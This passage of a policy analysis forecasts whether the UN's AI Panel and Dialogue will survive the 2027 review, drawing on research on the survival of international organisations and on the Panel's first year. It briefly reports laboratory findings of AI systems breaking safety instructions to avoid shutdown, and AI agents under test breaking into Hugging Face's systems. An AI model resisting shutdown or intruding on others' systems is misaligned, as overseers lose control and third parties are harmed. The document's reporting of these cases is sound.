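At the 2027 review, governments could renew the Panel and the Dialogue, merge them into other bodies or let them fade. Political scientists have counted how often each outcome occurred among other international organisations. But most of the organisations in their data were created by treaties, while the two AI bodies were created by a General Assembly resolution. A forecast therefore also needs a list of what became of earlier summit promises.

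### How many treaty organisations have died

*Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) cites a census of 561 intergovernmental organisations created since 1815, of which 218 (39 percent) no longer exist. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average. Successors replaced 28 percent of them, governments formally dissolved 27 percent, 22 percent gradually became inactive, and 19 percent merged with another organisation or were absorbed by one.

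The 39 percent mixes organisations from the nineteenth century with others founded in 2005, so it does not give the chance that a new organisation will fail by any particular date. For the AI bodies, a more useful figure is that only 47 of the 561 organisations, or about 8 percent, ended within ten years of their founding. The share of existing organisations that ended also varied greatly between decades, with about 5 percent ending in the 1980s and 18 percent in the 1990s, after the Cold War.

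Debre and Dijkstra looked more closely at a smaller sample of 150 organisations from a standard database of 534. They chose most of them at random but deliberately included a few prominent ones, such as the UN and NATO. By 2014, 89 of the 150 still existed, 36 had ended outright, 16 had been replaced by a successor, and 9 had been absorbed into another organisation. More had ended outright than had been replaced or absorbed.

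### Organisations that meet but achieve little

Counts of organisations that have closed miss those that stay open without making progress. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, calls these "zombies" and measures how common they were among 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. All 70 aimed for at least free trade among their members, so Gray could judge them by the same standard.

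Economists can predict how much two countries will trade from the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as a shared language. Gray counted an organisation as alive in a given year if it held at least one meeting and its members traded at least as much as predicted. Gray called it a zombie if it was active but its members traded less than predicted, and dead if a standard yearbook of international organisations left it out or listed it as inactive.

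About 52 percent of the organisations were alive, 38 percent were zombies and 10 percent were dead. These shares combine data from many years, and organisations can move between the categories. For example, the Arab Maghreb Union stopped holding full meetings in 1994, when Libya refused to take over the presidency, and revived after the Arab Spring.

Gray's measure is harsh, because members may trade little for reasons that no secretariat can change. It also misses organisations that find a new purpose, such as the Economic Community of West African States, which did little for trade but became an effective peacekeeper. Even if the true share of zombies were half as large, they would still outnumber dead organisations.

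Gray attributes much of the difference to staff. To estimate how hard each organisation found it to recruit good people, Gray used the extra pay that the US State Department gives its employees for working in the same city. Organisations in less attractive cities were more likely to be zombies, and so were those whose officials had little freedom to act. The link with cities held when Gray allowed for members' wealth and for conflicts between them. Those factors could otherwise have explained part of it, because less attractive cities tend to be in poorer or less stable countries.

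The agencies that supply the AI bodies' staff are based in New York, Geneva and Paris, so location should not deter recruits. It is less certain that the staff will be free to act, since they work for agencies with other priorities.

### What protects an organisation from closure

In Debre and Dijkstra's sample, a large staff was the only clear protection against death. Their estimates imply that organisations with more than 50 staff were 77 to 90 percent less likely to die in any given year than smaller ones. Larger secretariats can broker compromises, find new tasks when old ones disappear and lobby other governments when one stops paying.

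The true effect is probably smaller. Exact staff numbers were missing for a third of the sample, mostly for organisations that had failed. Debre and Dijkstra classed an organisation as small when they found no sign of a sizeable staff, so some failed organisations may count as small only because they left few records. Governments also tend to give more staff to organisations they already intend to keep.

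Only four large organisations in the sample closed. The League of Nations, the Rhineland Commission and the Soviet bloc's economic council all ended after major upheavals in world politics. The fourth, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, closed because computing was changing quickly and UNESCO was competing for the same work. The UN's AI panel and dialogue also face rapid change and plenty of competition, and they do not have a large staff of their own.

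Treaty clauses that let governments amend or withdraw from an agreement made no measurable difference to survival, which is surprising because negotiators include them to help organisations adapt. Replacement followed a different pattern from death. Governments were more likely to replace organisations with weak institutions and those whose members voted very differently from one another at the UN. The AI bodies have no enforcement powers and are open to governments that disagree on many issues, so their risk of replacement is higher than the overall rate. In their favour, organisations open to all countries died much less often than regional ones in the larger census.

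In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) studied withdrawals from 532 organisations since 1909 and found that, on average, they did not raise an organisation's risk of death. Withdrawals by founding members did raise that risk, but withdrawals by economically powerful members were associated with a better chance of survival, perhaps because the remaining members then united or agreed to reforms. This suggests that the AI bodies could survive a boycott by a major power, although governments cannot formally withdraw from the panel because they are not members of it.

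Major international organisations seldom close. *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies 21 that have died since 1815, a considerably lower rate than among minor ones. Officials' efforts may be part of the reason. *The Survival of International Organizations* (Dijkstra and von Allwörden, 2025), which draws on more than 100 interviews about six threatened organisations, concludes that officials' ability to respond depends on leadership, internal structure and outside allies. A secretariat on loan from other agencies has fewer people whose jobs depend on keeping the AI bodies open.

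### Independence on paper and in practice

An organisation can survive for decades and still do its job badly. *Beyond Institutional Design* (Lall, 2017) therefore looks at performance, defined as achieving stated goals, using money well and responding to a wide range of interested groups. It uses ratings of 53 organisations by the governments of Britain, Australia, Sweden, the Netherlands and Denmark. The five governments mostly agreed on which organisations did well.

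Lall then surveyed the heads of all 53 organisations. He asked whether permanent staff proposed policies and drafted the budget and agenda, and whether the governing body decided by majority vote or unanimity. He combined their answers with figures on how much money came from non-governmental sources to measure how independent each organisation was in practice, and compiled a second measure from the organisations' written rules.

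Bodies that were more independent in practice had clearly better ratings in five of six statistical tests. Independence on paper did not reliably predict ratings in any of the tests, and it was only weakly related to independence in practice. For example, the rules of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) let its head propose policies and draft the budget, but committees of government delegates actually do this work. The FAO had one of the lowest ratings, while the World Food Programme, which has a similar purpose and about as many staff, had one of the highest.

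Governments may also give more freedom to organisations that already perform well, which would produce the same pattern. Lall tried to rule this out with a further test based on how technical each organisation's work is. The result supported him, but the test assumes that technical work does not improve performance except through greater freedom, which he acknowledges he cannot verify.

The findings support one feature of the Panel's design, which is that governments do not edit its reports. They also suggest that the founding resolution does not reliably predict how independent the Panel will be once it needs staff, data and money. Lall's measure fits AI badly in one respect, because it treats non-government funding as a source of independence. A panel funded mainly by donations from AI companies would score well on that item even though it depended on the firms it assesses.

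### Why treaty organisations are an imperfect guide

Neither AI body would qualify for most of these datasets. The usual definition requires at least three member states, regular meetings and a permanent secretariat. The census also leaves out organisations that other organisations created, because governments often join them automatically and they may begin and end for different reasons.

That exclusion removes a large share of international bodies. *Inertia and change in the constellation of international governmental organizations, 1981–1992* (Shanks, Jacobson and Kaplan, 1996) included such offshoots and found that existing organisations, rather than governments, had created most of the new ones. A third of the organisations that existed in 1981 were defunct by 1992. If the risk was constant, about 3.6 percent died each year, which implies a risk of roughly 12 percent over the three and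 a half years between the founding resolution and the end of the first Panel members' term. This rate is probably too high for ordinary times, because the Soviet bloc collapsed during the period and most of its organisations ended with it.

The AI bodies rest on a General Assembly resolution, so the Assembly can end them by a vote, without amending a treaty. But a government that loses interest would gain very little by closing them, because no parliament has to ratify them and no government owes them a yearly fee.

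UN officials may also want to keep bodies they helped create. Johnson (2014) found that officials of existing organisations helped design about two-thirds of today's intergovernmental organisations. The AI bodies fit this pattern, since they grew out of the Advisory Body's proposal.

### What became of ten summit promises

The table lists ten creations that governments agreed on or welcomed at UN summits between 1992 and 2015. The third column gives each one's first formal review, or the nearest equivalent if there was none.

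| Creation | Summit | First test | Result | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Sustainable Development | Rio de Janeiro, 1992 | 1997 review | Continued | Replaced in 2013 |
| World Ocean Assessment | Johannesburg, 2002 | End of first cycle, 2015 | Continued | Third edition launched in 2026 |
| World Solidarity Fund | Johannesburg, 2002 | Raising money | Failed | Inactive |
| Digital Solidarity Fund | Geneva and Tunis, 2003 and 2005 | Raising money | Failed | Closed |
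| Peacebuilding Commission | New York, 2005 | 2010 review | Continued | Still active |
| Human Rights Council | New York, 2005 | 2011 review | Continued | Still active |
| Internet Governance Forum | Tunis, 2005 | 2010 renewal | Continued | Permanent since 2025 |
| High-level Political Forum | Rio de Janeiro, 2012 | 2021 review | Continued | Still active |
| Global Sustainable Development Report | Rio de Janeiro, 2012 | After the 2019 report | Continued | Third report due in 2027 |
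| Technology forum | Addis Ababa and New York, 2015 | Meeting again after 2016 | Continued | Due to meet in 2027 |

The Commission on Sustainable Development had 53 member governments and met every year to follow up on the promises made at the 1992 Rio summit. In 2007 and 2011, its members failed to agree on the policy texts they had met to negotiate. At the next Rio summit, in 2012, governments decided to replace this weak discussion body with another one, the High-level Political Forum, which is open to every UN member. The commission held its last session in September 2013, and the forum first met a few days later.

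The Peacebuilding Commission has 31 member governments and began by working on Burundi and Sierra Leone. The ambassadors who led its 2010 review concluded that it had not yet fulfilled its founders' hopes, but the General Assembly and the Security Council kept it.

The Human Rights Council has more power than any other body in the table. Its 47 member governments can order investigations by majority vote, and it reviews the human rights record of every UN member in turn. In 2011 the General Assembly kept the council as its subsidiary instead of raising its status within the UN.

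The technology forum is the closest to the Dialogue in form. It meets in New York for two days a year to discuss how science and technology can help meet the Sustainable Development Goals. Two co-chairs write a summary for the High-level Political Forum. The technology forum has run this way for ten years, but no major agreement is known to have started from one of its summaries.

The two funds had a harder task. Governments agreed in Johannesburg to create the World Solidarity Fund to fight poverty, and the UN Development Programme opened an account for it in 2003, but it received hardly any money. Senegal championed the Digital Solidarity Fund, which opened in Geneva in 2005. Its backers hoped that public bodies would ask their technology suppliers to donate 1 percent of the value of each contract. Governments meeting in Tunis welcomed the fund but kept contributions voluntary, and it closed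 within a few years.

Neither fund is a summit-created body, and the Digital Solidarity Fund was a foundation outside the UN. The table includes them because they show what can happen to a summit promise that relies on voluntary money. The AI bodies are less exposed to a shortage of money than the funds were, because a forum can still meet on a small budget, while a fund can do nothing without money.

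### Estimating the chance of survival

Suppose that *k* of *n* comparable bodies continued after their first test. The simplest estimate for the next one is *k*/*n*, but this gives 100 percent whenever every known case succeeded, which is too confident for a short list. Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician, corrects for this. It estimates the chance as

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

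The rule has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. It assumes that every success rate was equally likely before we saw any cases, and that the next case resembles the earlier ones.

| Cases included | Continued | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight bodies, forums and report series | 8 of 8 | 9/10 | 90% |
| The same eight and the World Solidarity Fund | 8 of 9 | 9/11 | 82% |
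| All ten | 8 of 10 | 9/12 | 75% |
| All ten and six forgotten failures | 8 of 16 | 9/18 | 50% |

Adding the two funds lowers the estimate by 15 percentage points. As the last row shows, six more failures would have to be missing from the list to bring the estimate down to 50%. That is a lot, but that many could be missing, because summit texts are long and nobody keeps a register of unfulfilled promises.

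The figures are also imprecise. With all ten cases, the same method gives a 95 percent range of about 48 to 94 percent. The cases are not independent either, since three of the eight survivors came out of summits in 2005, and the High-level Political Forum exists because the Commission on Sustainable Development did not last.

Governments will most likely keep both the Panel and the Dialogue or neither, because the same resolution created them and the same review will consider them. Multiplying the two 75 percent estimates, which gives 56 percent, would therefore understate the chance that both survive.

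Eight percent of treaty organisations died in their first decade, which is consistent with the table and suggests that 75 percent is too low. A reasonable starting estimate is that each AI body has a 75 to 90 percent chance of continuing after the 2027 review. This estimate covers only the first test. Counting the Commission on Sustainable Development as a failure, because governments later replaced it, would reduce the count to seven of ten and lower the estimate to 67 percent.

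### Measuring influence instead

The eight that survived include a peacebuilding body that disappointed its own reviewers and an ocean report that few officials used. Passing a first review is therefore very weak evidence that governments act on a body's work.

Lall's three-part definition of performance is an improvement, but it would be too easy for the Panel to satisfy. The Panel would achieve its stated goal by publishing on time, even if nobody read the report. A stricter measure would count the government decisions that a body changed. To count, a decision should meet three conditions:

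- It draws on a particular finding or agreed point from the body, and does more than welcome its work.
- Governments had not already settled the matter before the body reported.
- It commits someone to something, such as a rule, a budget or the opening of negotiations.

The second condition is the hardest to check. Gray could compare actual trade with the trade economists would expect without any organisation. Nobody has a similar prediction for AI policy, so an observer would have to look for governments that changed their position after a report, or for wording in a negotiated text that came only from the Panel. Even the IPCC's first report meets this condition only in part, because governments were already considering a climate treaty before they read it.

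Of the ten creations in the table, only the Human Rights Council clearly passes. One of its working groups drafted a protocol that lets children complain to a UN committee when a country violates their rights, and the Assembly adopted it as a treaty in 2011. The Commission on Sustainable Development has a weaker claim because its talks on forests led to a separate UN forum in 2000, but not to a treaty. The ocean assessment may have helped governments prepare the high-seas negotiations, but there is little evidence for this.

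One success in ten gives an estimate of 2/12, or 17 percent. This may be too high for the Panel, because the one success, the Human Rights Council, consists of governments that can negotiate and vote on texts. Without it, there are no successes in nine, and the estimate falls to 1/11, or 9 percent.

The two report series resemble the Panel most, but they are too few to use alone. With no successes in two cases, Laplace's rule gives 1/4, or 25 percent. This is higher than the estimate from the longer list because the imaginary success the rule adds has a large effect when there are so few real cases. The longer list is the better guide, and it suggests a 10 to 20 percent chance of real influence, before accounting for anything specific to AI.

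## Expert panels and forums on AI created by other summits

AI could be an exception to these rates, because the technology changes within months and companies have enormous sums at stake. Earlier expert bodies on AI give some idea of whether this speed and money matter. Canada and France planned the first, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), as an IPCC for AI, and it lasted four years as a separate organisation.

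### How the first "IPCC for AI" ended up inside the OECD

Canada proposed an International Panel on AI in 2018, when it chaired the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. France took up the plan as chair in 2019. According to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), every G7 government except the United States supported it. The first Trump administration joined in 2020, partly to influence the project and partly to build a coalition to isolate China. It wanted no association with climate change or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), so the founders changed the name to the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). Fifteen members launched GPAI that year, with a secretariat at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

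Canada and France kept most control. Centres in Montreal and Paris organised the working groups, and other members had little say over what the experts did. Money was also a problem. To attract members, the founders had let them expect that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind, and governments find it nearly impossible to pay another government's centre. Staff left often. The Brookings article estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. That is close to what the IPCC has received on average and several times the IGF's usual income.

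Members also disagreed about what GPAI was for. Experts joined expecting to recommend policy, but the United States and some large European governments insisted that policy was a job for officials and that GPAI should supply practical tools. The experts grew frustrated and produced little that anyone could use. Meanwhile, the OECD's own network of experts produced a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and work on tracking incidents, which attracted people who wanted results.

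The OECD's agreement to host GPAI's secretariat was due to expire in December 2023, and talks on a new one failed, according to GPAI (2024). Members extended the existing agreement by six months while they considered whether to set up a secretariat outside the OECD or merge with the OECD's work on AI. They chose the merger. In July 2024, the OECD announced the resulting partnership of 44 countries, which kept the GPAI name (OECD, 2024).

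The OECD absorbed GPAI. The Brookings account strongly favours the OECD, so it may understate what GPAI achieved alone, though it credits the founders with nearly doubling the membership to 29. Under the merger plan, a plenary of governments must approve by consensus any document that carries the GPAI name. GPAI therefore came to resemble the IPCC in requiring government approval at the same time as it gave up its independence.

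The resolution that created the UN's Panel avoids two of these problems. Governments decided before any expert joined that the Panel would not recommend policy, and no pair of governments runs its work. But under the resolution, the Panel relies on voluntary funding, like GPAI.

### A report that governments comment on but do not approve

After the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN Panel, to lead an assessment of advanced AI. An interim version of the International AI Safety Report came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). The second full report followed in February 2026. The three versions appeared shortly before follow-up summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, respectively.

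The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first edition, which gave Bengio the final decision on the scope, the writers and the wording. Countries that attended the Bletchley summit could each nominate one member of an advisory panel to comment on drafts. If the advisers could not agree, the chair decided, and any who still objected could have their views noted in a footnote or appendix. Like the UN Panel, the writers make no policy recommendations.

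Twenty-nine countries, including China, India, Brazil, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, nominated advisers for the 2026 edition, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN. The United States supported the 2025 edition but declined to support this one.

This support commits governments to very little. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the advisers' contribution as "technical feedback only" and warn that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government. But the arrangement meant that the American refusal could not delay the report or change a sentence, whereas a US delegation could have done both at an IPCC approval session.

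The report seems to have had some influence without government approval. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July 2026 discussion in which policy specialists said that the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law. The reporting rules in SB 53, a California law on the most capable AI models, also draw on it and on a report written for the state. The speakers in the discussion were anonymous, and similar categories do not prove that Chinese officials took them from the report. Still, this is more influence than anyone has shown for the UN's ocean or sustainability reports. It is less than the IPCC has had, because these are domestic laws and no international negotiation is known to have started from the report.

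AI's rapid progress is a problem for any yearly assessment. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The UN Panel's first report estimates that the length of software tasks agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the half-hour figure would be three to eight times too low after a year. Officials who need to know what current systems can do will therefore need updates between editions, which the UN Panel could provide through its thematic briefs.

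The report also depends heavily on the UK government. Nine of the 14 people in the 2026 secretariat work for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the other five work for Mila, a research institute in Montreal. Under the 2024 rules, which covered only the first report, the secretariat was to look into options for later ones. A change in the UK government's priorities could end the series more easily than a General Assembly vote could end the Panel.

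### What two young bodies add to the forecast

Neither GPAI nor the safety report came out of a UN summit, so they don't belong in the list of ten summit creations. Adding them would lower the estimate from Laplace's rule only slightly, from 75 percent to 71 percent (10/14), because 9 of 12 would have continued. This count treats GPAI as a failure, because it lost its independence when its hosting agreement ran out, and the safety report as a success, because it continued after its first edition.

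GPAI's main problems were unclear aims, uncertain funding and members who felt left out. Other international bodies have had the same problems, and there is little sign that AI's rapid development or commercial importance caused GPAI's. The pace of development may instead have made governments act faster. The safety report went from a summit to an interim edition in six months, whereas the ocean assessment took 13 years.

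These bodies are too new to show whether governments will keep using their reports. The safety report has had only two full editions, both published while public interest in AI was high. If governments negotiate an AI treaty in the 2030s, the early reports may seem more important than they do now.

### Two new organisations in July 2026

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan were among the signatories. Brazil, Serbia and ten African countries also signed, according to The Next Web's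 *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*.

Seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026), and by November there were 38 founding members. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to *Roundup* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. Cao and Sun (2026), also of Xinhua, reported that China was the first country to ratify it and was still working to get the organisation running.

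*世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), from China's state broadcaster CCTV News, describes WAICO's planned work. The priority is to help developing countries build their own capacity through training, technical cooperation and joint research. WAICO would also match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and support the UN's work, including the Global Digital Compact. Members would accept no "unnecessary" limits on their own development of AI. The list does not include scientific assessments, so WAICO overlaps with the Dialogue much more than with the Panel.

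The specialists whose discussion Tanner and colleagues summarise called WAICO more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments, and noted that no Western country had joined. They also said that few African countries had, although ten of the signatories, about a third, were African. Their discussion took place a week after the signing, before WAICO had done any work they could assess. WAICO will probably survive its early years, as most treaty organisations do, and it has a wealthy host, but it has no record yet from which to judge its influence.

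The ITU, a UN agency, launched the AI for Good Global Commission on 2 July 2026 and provides its secretariat. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, chairs it with Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce. The roughly 44 members include other heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. They first met on 8 July in Geneva, the day after the Dialogue ended there.

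The commission's first priority is the 2.2 billion people who have no internet access. Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) suggested that the commission might have the most success with this goal and would struggle to agree on concrete goals in other areas. The ITU's *AI for Good Commission Strategic Overview* describes the commission as a complement to the Panel and the Dialogue, modelled on a broadband commission that the ITU and UNESCO have run for more than 15 years. But chief executives may be more interested in the seats it offers them beside presidents than in a place in the Dialogue's plenary. The ITU also lends staff to the secretariat of the Panel and the Dialogue, so the commission could compete with both for the ITU's attention.

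### Whether competition weakens the UN bodies

Governments forum-shop when they take an issue to the organisation most likely to give them the result they want. They now have many options on AI. The United States can coordinate supply chains for chips and minerals through Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025. China can offer training through WAICO. If the most powerful governments settle the important subjects with friendly governments elsewhere, the Dialogue will consist only of speeches.

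There are some early signs of this. Governments dropped AI incidents from the Dialogue's list of subjects, but the OECD works on tracking them and G7 leaders discussed sharing information about them in June 2026. Capacity-building may also move to other bodies. In consultations before the first Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank it first, and WAICO promises to provide training that the Dialogue can only discuss.

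However, the Advisory Body argued for the UN bodies in 2024 on the grounds that only they include every state. The newer venues still leave out most governments.

| Venue | Governments taking part | UN members outside it |
|---|---|---|
| GPAI after the merger, 2024 | 44 | 149 |
| WAICO, November 2026 | 38 | About 155 |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | 29 nominated advisers | 164 |
| Pax Silica, June 2026 | 24 signatories, including the EU | About 170 |
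| The Dialogue | Open to all 193 | None |

Guterres used this argument at the Shanghai conference where China announced WAICO. He called WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative but added that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

WAICO may not stay small, however. China has invited more countries to join, and *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, a short policy briefing, describes it as open to all sovereign states. But countries have to sign a treaty to join WAICO, and some may not want to associate themselves so publicly with China. Any UN member can attend the Dialogue without choosing a side.

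So far governments have mostly joined new venues without leaving old ones. Brazil and Serbia belong to GPAI and also signed the WAICO agreement. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026, signed the WAICO agreement in July and has a seat on the AI for Good Global Commission. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 safety report to risks from the most advanced systems, partly to complement the UN Panel's work, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The narrower scope avoids duplication but leaves the Panel with a broad remit, like those of the ocean and sustainability reports.

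The Brookings article on GPAI argues that a network of overlapping organisations is more flexible and harder for one interest to capture. In 2024 it advised the UN to bring existing bodies together rather than build a new one. The UN created two new ones, but one speaker in the July 2026 discussion still thought the UN's most plausible role was "conductor of an orchestra". That role would suit the Dialogue, though it has no authority over the other organisations and would depend on their cooperation.

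Universal membership is therefore stronger evidence that the UN bodies will survive than that they will be influential. Competition makes the Dialogue more likely to end up like the IGF.

It also makes the Dialogue more likely to be absorbed by another body, as GPAI was when it merged with an organisation that did similar work and had steadier funding. Governments would probably look for a host within the UN, because moving the Dialogue into the OECD or WAICO would shut most of them out. The consultations on common understandings should show more clearly whether governments are forum shopping. If a government keeps a subject out of the consultations and then signs an agreement on it with a smaller group, the UN will have lost work that it could have done.

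## The AI Panel's first year

On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. Guterres had picked them from more than 2,600 candidates and presented them as a single list. The Assembly had adopted the founding resolution without a vote, but the United States requested one on the appointments. It and Paraguay voted no.

The US representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

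Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained in the vote on its members because of the expert Russia had nominated. It saw a potential conflict of interest in his links with Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on all 40 experts as a single list, so Ukraine could not vote on him separately. Tunisia also abstained.

Most other speakers were favourable. Uruguay, speaking for the G77, regretted that anyone had called a vote. The EU, also speaking for 15 other countries, said the members' independence was essential to the Panel's legitimacy. China wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue. According to Euronews (2026), Guterres said the Panel would let all countries engage "on an equal footing" whatever their technological capacity.

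The other 72 UN members did not vote. Many may have been absent, but 117 votes is well short of the 170 that created the Human Rights Council. It was still more than enough to appoint the Panel. American opposition will matter more later, because a government that objects to the Panel's existence is unlikely to accept its findings. The United States belonged to the IPCC for more than three decades before leaving, but the Panel started without American support.

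### Seventeen weeks to a first report

According to Oweke, the Panel first met in New York on 3 March. It published its preliminary report on 1 July, about seventeen weeks later. On 19 June, at the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Yoshua Bengio and his co-chair, the Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa, explained how the members had worked.

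The members divided into seven working groups, on subjects from the science of AI to child safety. Each member ranked the groups and chose where to contribute. Each group had a volunteer who kept it on schedule but had no extra say in its decisions. Any member could read another group's drafts and attend its meetings.

In April they met for three days in Madrid, where they settled the report's structure and scope. They also formed an editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to make urgent decisions about the text. From then on most members had two or three meetings a week. Ressa told reporters at the launch that they had written the report in "about a month and a half", according to a United Nations transcript.

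UN staff helped produce the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). The report names three people from the United Nations University who supported the editing and drafting. They answered to the Panel on content and to the university on administrative matters. Nine officials from other parts of the UN, including the ITU and UNESCO, served as rapporteurs. Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, says several members of its community also contributed, but does not specify what they did. Britain asked the co-chairs in June how Panel members and non-members had divided the drafting.

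The Panel mentions no outside review of its draft and lists consultation with external experts as future work. In a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN official who coordinates the secretariat, nevertheless said the report had put "independently verified" facts about AI's unequal benefits on the record. The members may be independent of governments and companies, but that does not mean other experts have checked their work.

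At least one citation suggests that a review would have been useful. To support a statement that pupils have gained from well-designed AI tools, the Panel cites a 2017 study of One Laptop per Child, a programme that gave children computers rather than AI tools. The reference list also repeats several works, so its 386 entries overstate the number of sources. These errors are small, and the Panel called the report preliminary, but the IPCC's mistake about Himalayan glaciers was also a single sentence in a long report, and it led to an outside inquiry.

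### How the members dealt with disagreement

In Madrid the members discussed what to do if one of them objected strongly enough to hold up the report. They decided that each member would read the final text and either sign off or refuse, and that the report would record any refusal at the end. Nobody refused. Bengio told the Assembly that no member could veto the majority's view.

The Panel's procedure is a sensible way to keep a yearly report on time, and it avoids the delays that the IPCC's consensus rule allows. But it records only a member's refusal to sign, while most scientific disputes are about particular findings. The report's disclaimer refers to a "broad consensus" and notes that no member has to endorse every point, so readers cannot tell which points members disputed.

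Ressa called the published findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested claims had needed more evidence and negotiation. If so, the report understates what its most worried members believe, and probably also what its most optimistic members hope. Ressa said that members had argued over the balance between risks and opportunities, and that those from the global South had pressed for more on opportunities.

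The Panel is more open about gaps in the research. It lists seven areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including the effect of AI on jobs and on economy-wide productivity. It also reports conflicting results. One study found that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15 percent relative to other workers, while Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The Panel takes the contrast as evidence that institutions influence the outcome. That is plausible, but differences in method and in the workers studied could explain part of the contrast. The Panel does not use standard terms for confidence, as the IPCC does, so readers have to guess how sure its members are.

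### Why the Panel makes no recommendations

The founding resolution requires the report to be non-prescriptive, and both co-chairs defend the rule. Bengio argued that recommendations would quickly politicise the Panel and make it harder to stick to the evidence. Just before the launch, the US government lifted an order that had forced the AI company Anthropic to withdraw two models. A reporter at the launch asked why the Panel had not proposed an international body to examine new AI models before their release. Bengio replied that such recommendations were not the Panel's role.

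Not all governments accept this limit. In June the G77 asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China hoped for practical ones. India and Switzerland wanted the Panel to keep away from policy. Most of the governments that want advice had also wanted a larger role in the Panel during the 2025 negotiations, so a report without recommendations may disappoint them again.

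Some passages of the report come close to recommending policy anyway. The Panel writes that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems. It calls a UN platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists "one promising option", and suggests that the Global Fund on AI proposed by Guterres may help countries pool resources. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration* treats the fund as the Panel's proposed solution and criticises it as inadequate. The article points out that a country can build its own data centres and still depend on foreign chips, cloud services and AI models.

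A report on whether safeguards work will imply that some need improvement, so some overlap with policy is hard to avoid. But naming a fund that the Secretary-General wants, in a report his officials helped prepare, gives the Panel's opponents an easy argument.

### What the preliminary report found

Ressa's three main points to reporters were that AI progress is not slowing, that power is concentrating, and that control "is not guaranteed". The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8 to 45 percent in 16 months. The United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 percent. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and researchers have no reliable method for keeping highly autonomous systems under control.

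The report also finds that AI helps most where other services already work. In India, AI has screened more than 600,000 people for an eye disease linked to diabetes, and it prevented blindness because a care network could treat the patients it identified. Speakers of most of the world's 7,000 languages get little benefit from AI. In Tigrinya, which millions of people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". There are more than 40 types of policy instrument for governing AI, but few people measure whether they work.

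The Panel's main message to governments is that they face an "evidence dilemma". If they wait for good evidence before acting, it may be too late to prevent harm. The Panel took this idea from the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also leads, so the two reports overlap considerably on advanced AI. The UN report adds most on human rights, languages, children and development, which the 2026 safety report largely left out.

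Xinhua, China's state news agency, covered the report neutrally. Its *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) repeated much of the press release, including Bengio's warning that science cannot guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The coverage suggests that Chinese officials did not see the report as hostile, though it does not commit the government to anything.

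### The first thematic brief

In July the Panel planned briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, among other subjects. The EU had suggested nine topics. Then, over the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Panel made this incident the subject of its first brief, which it released on 21 September as world leaders gathered in New York.

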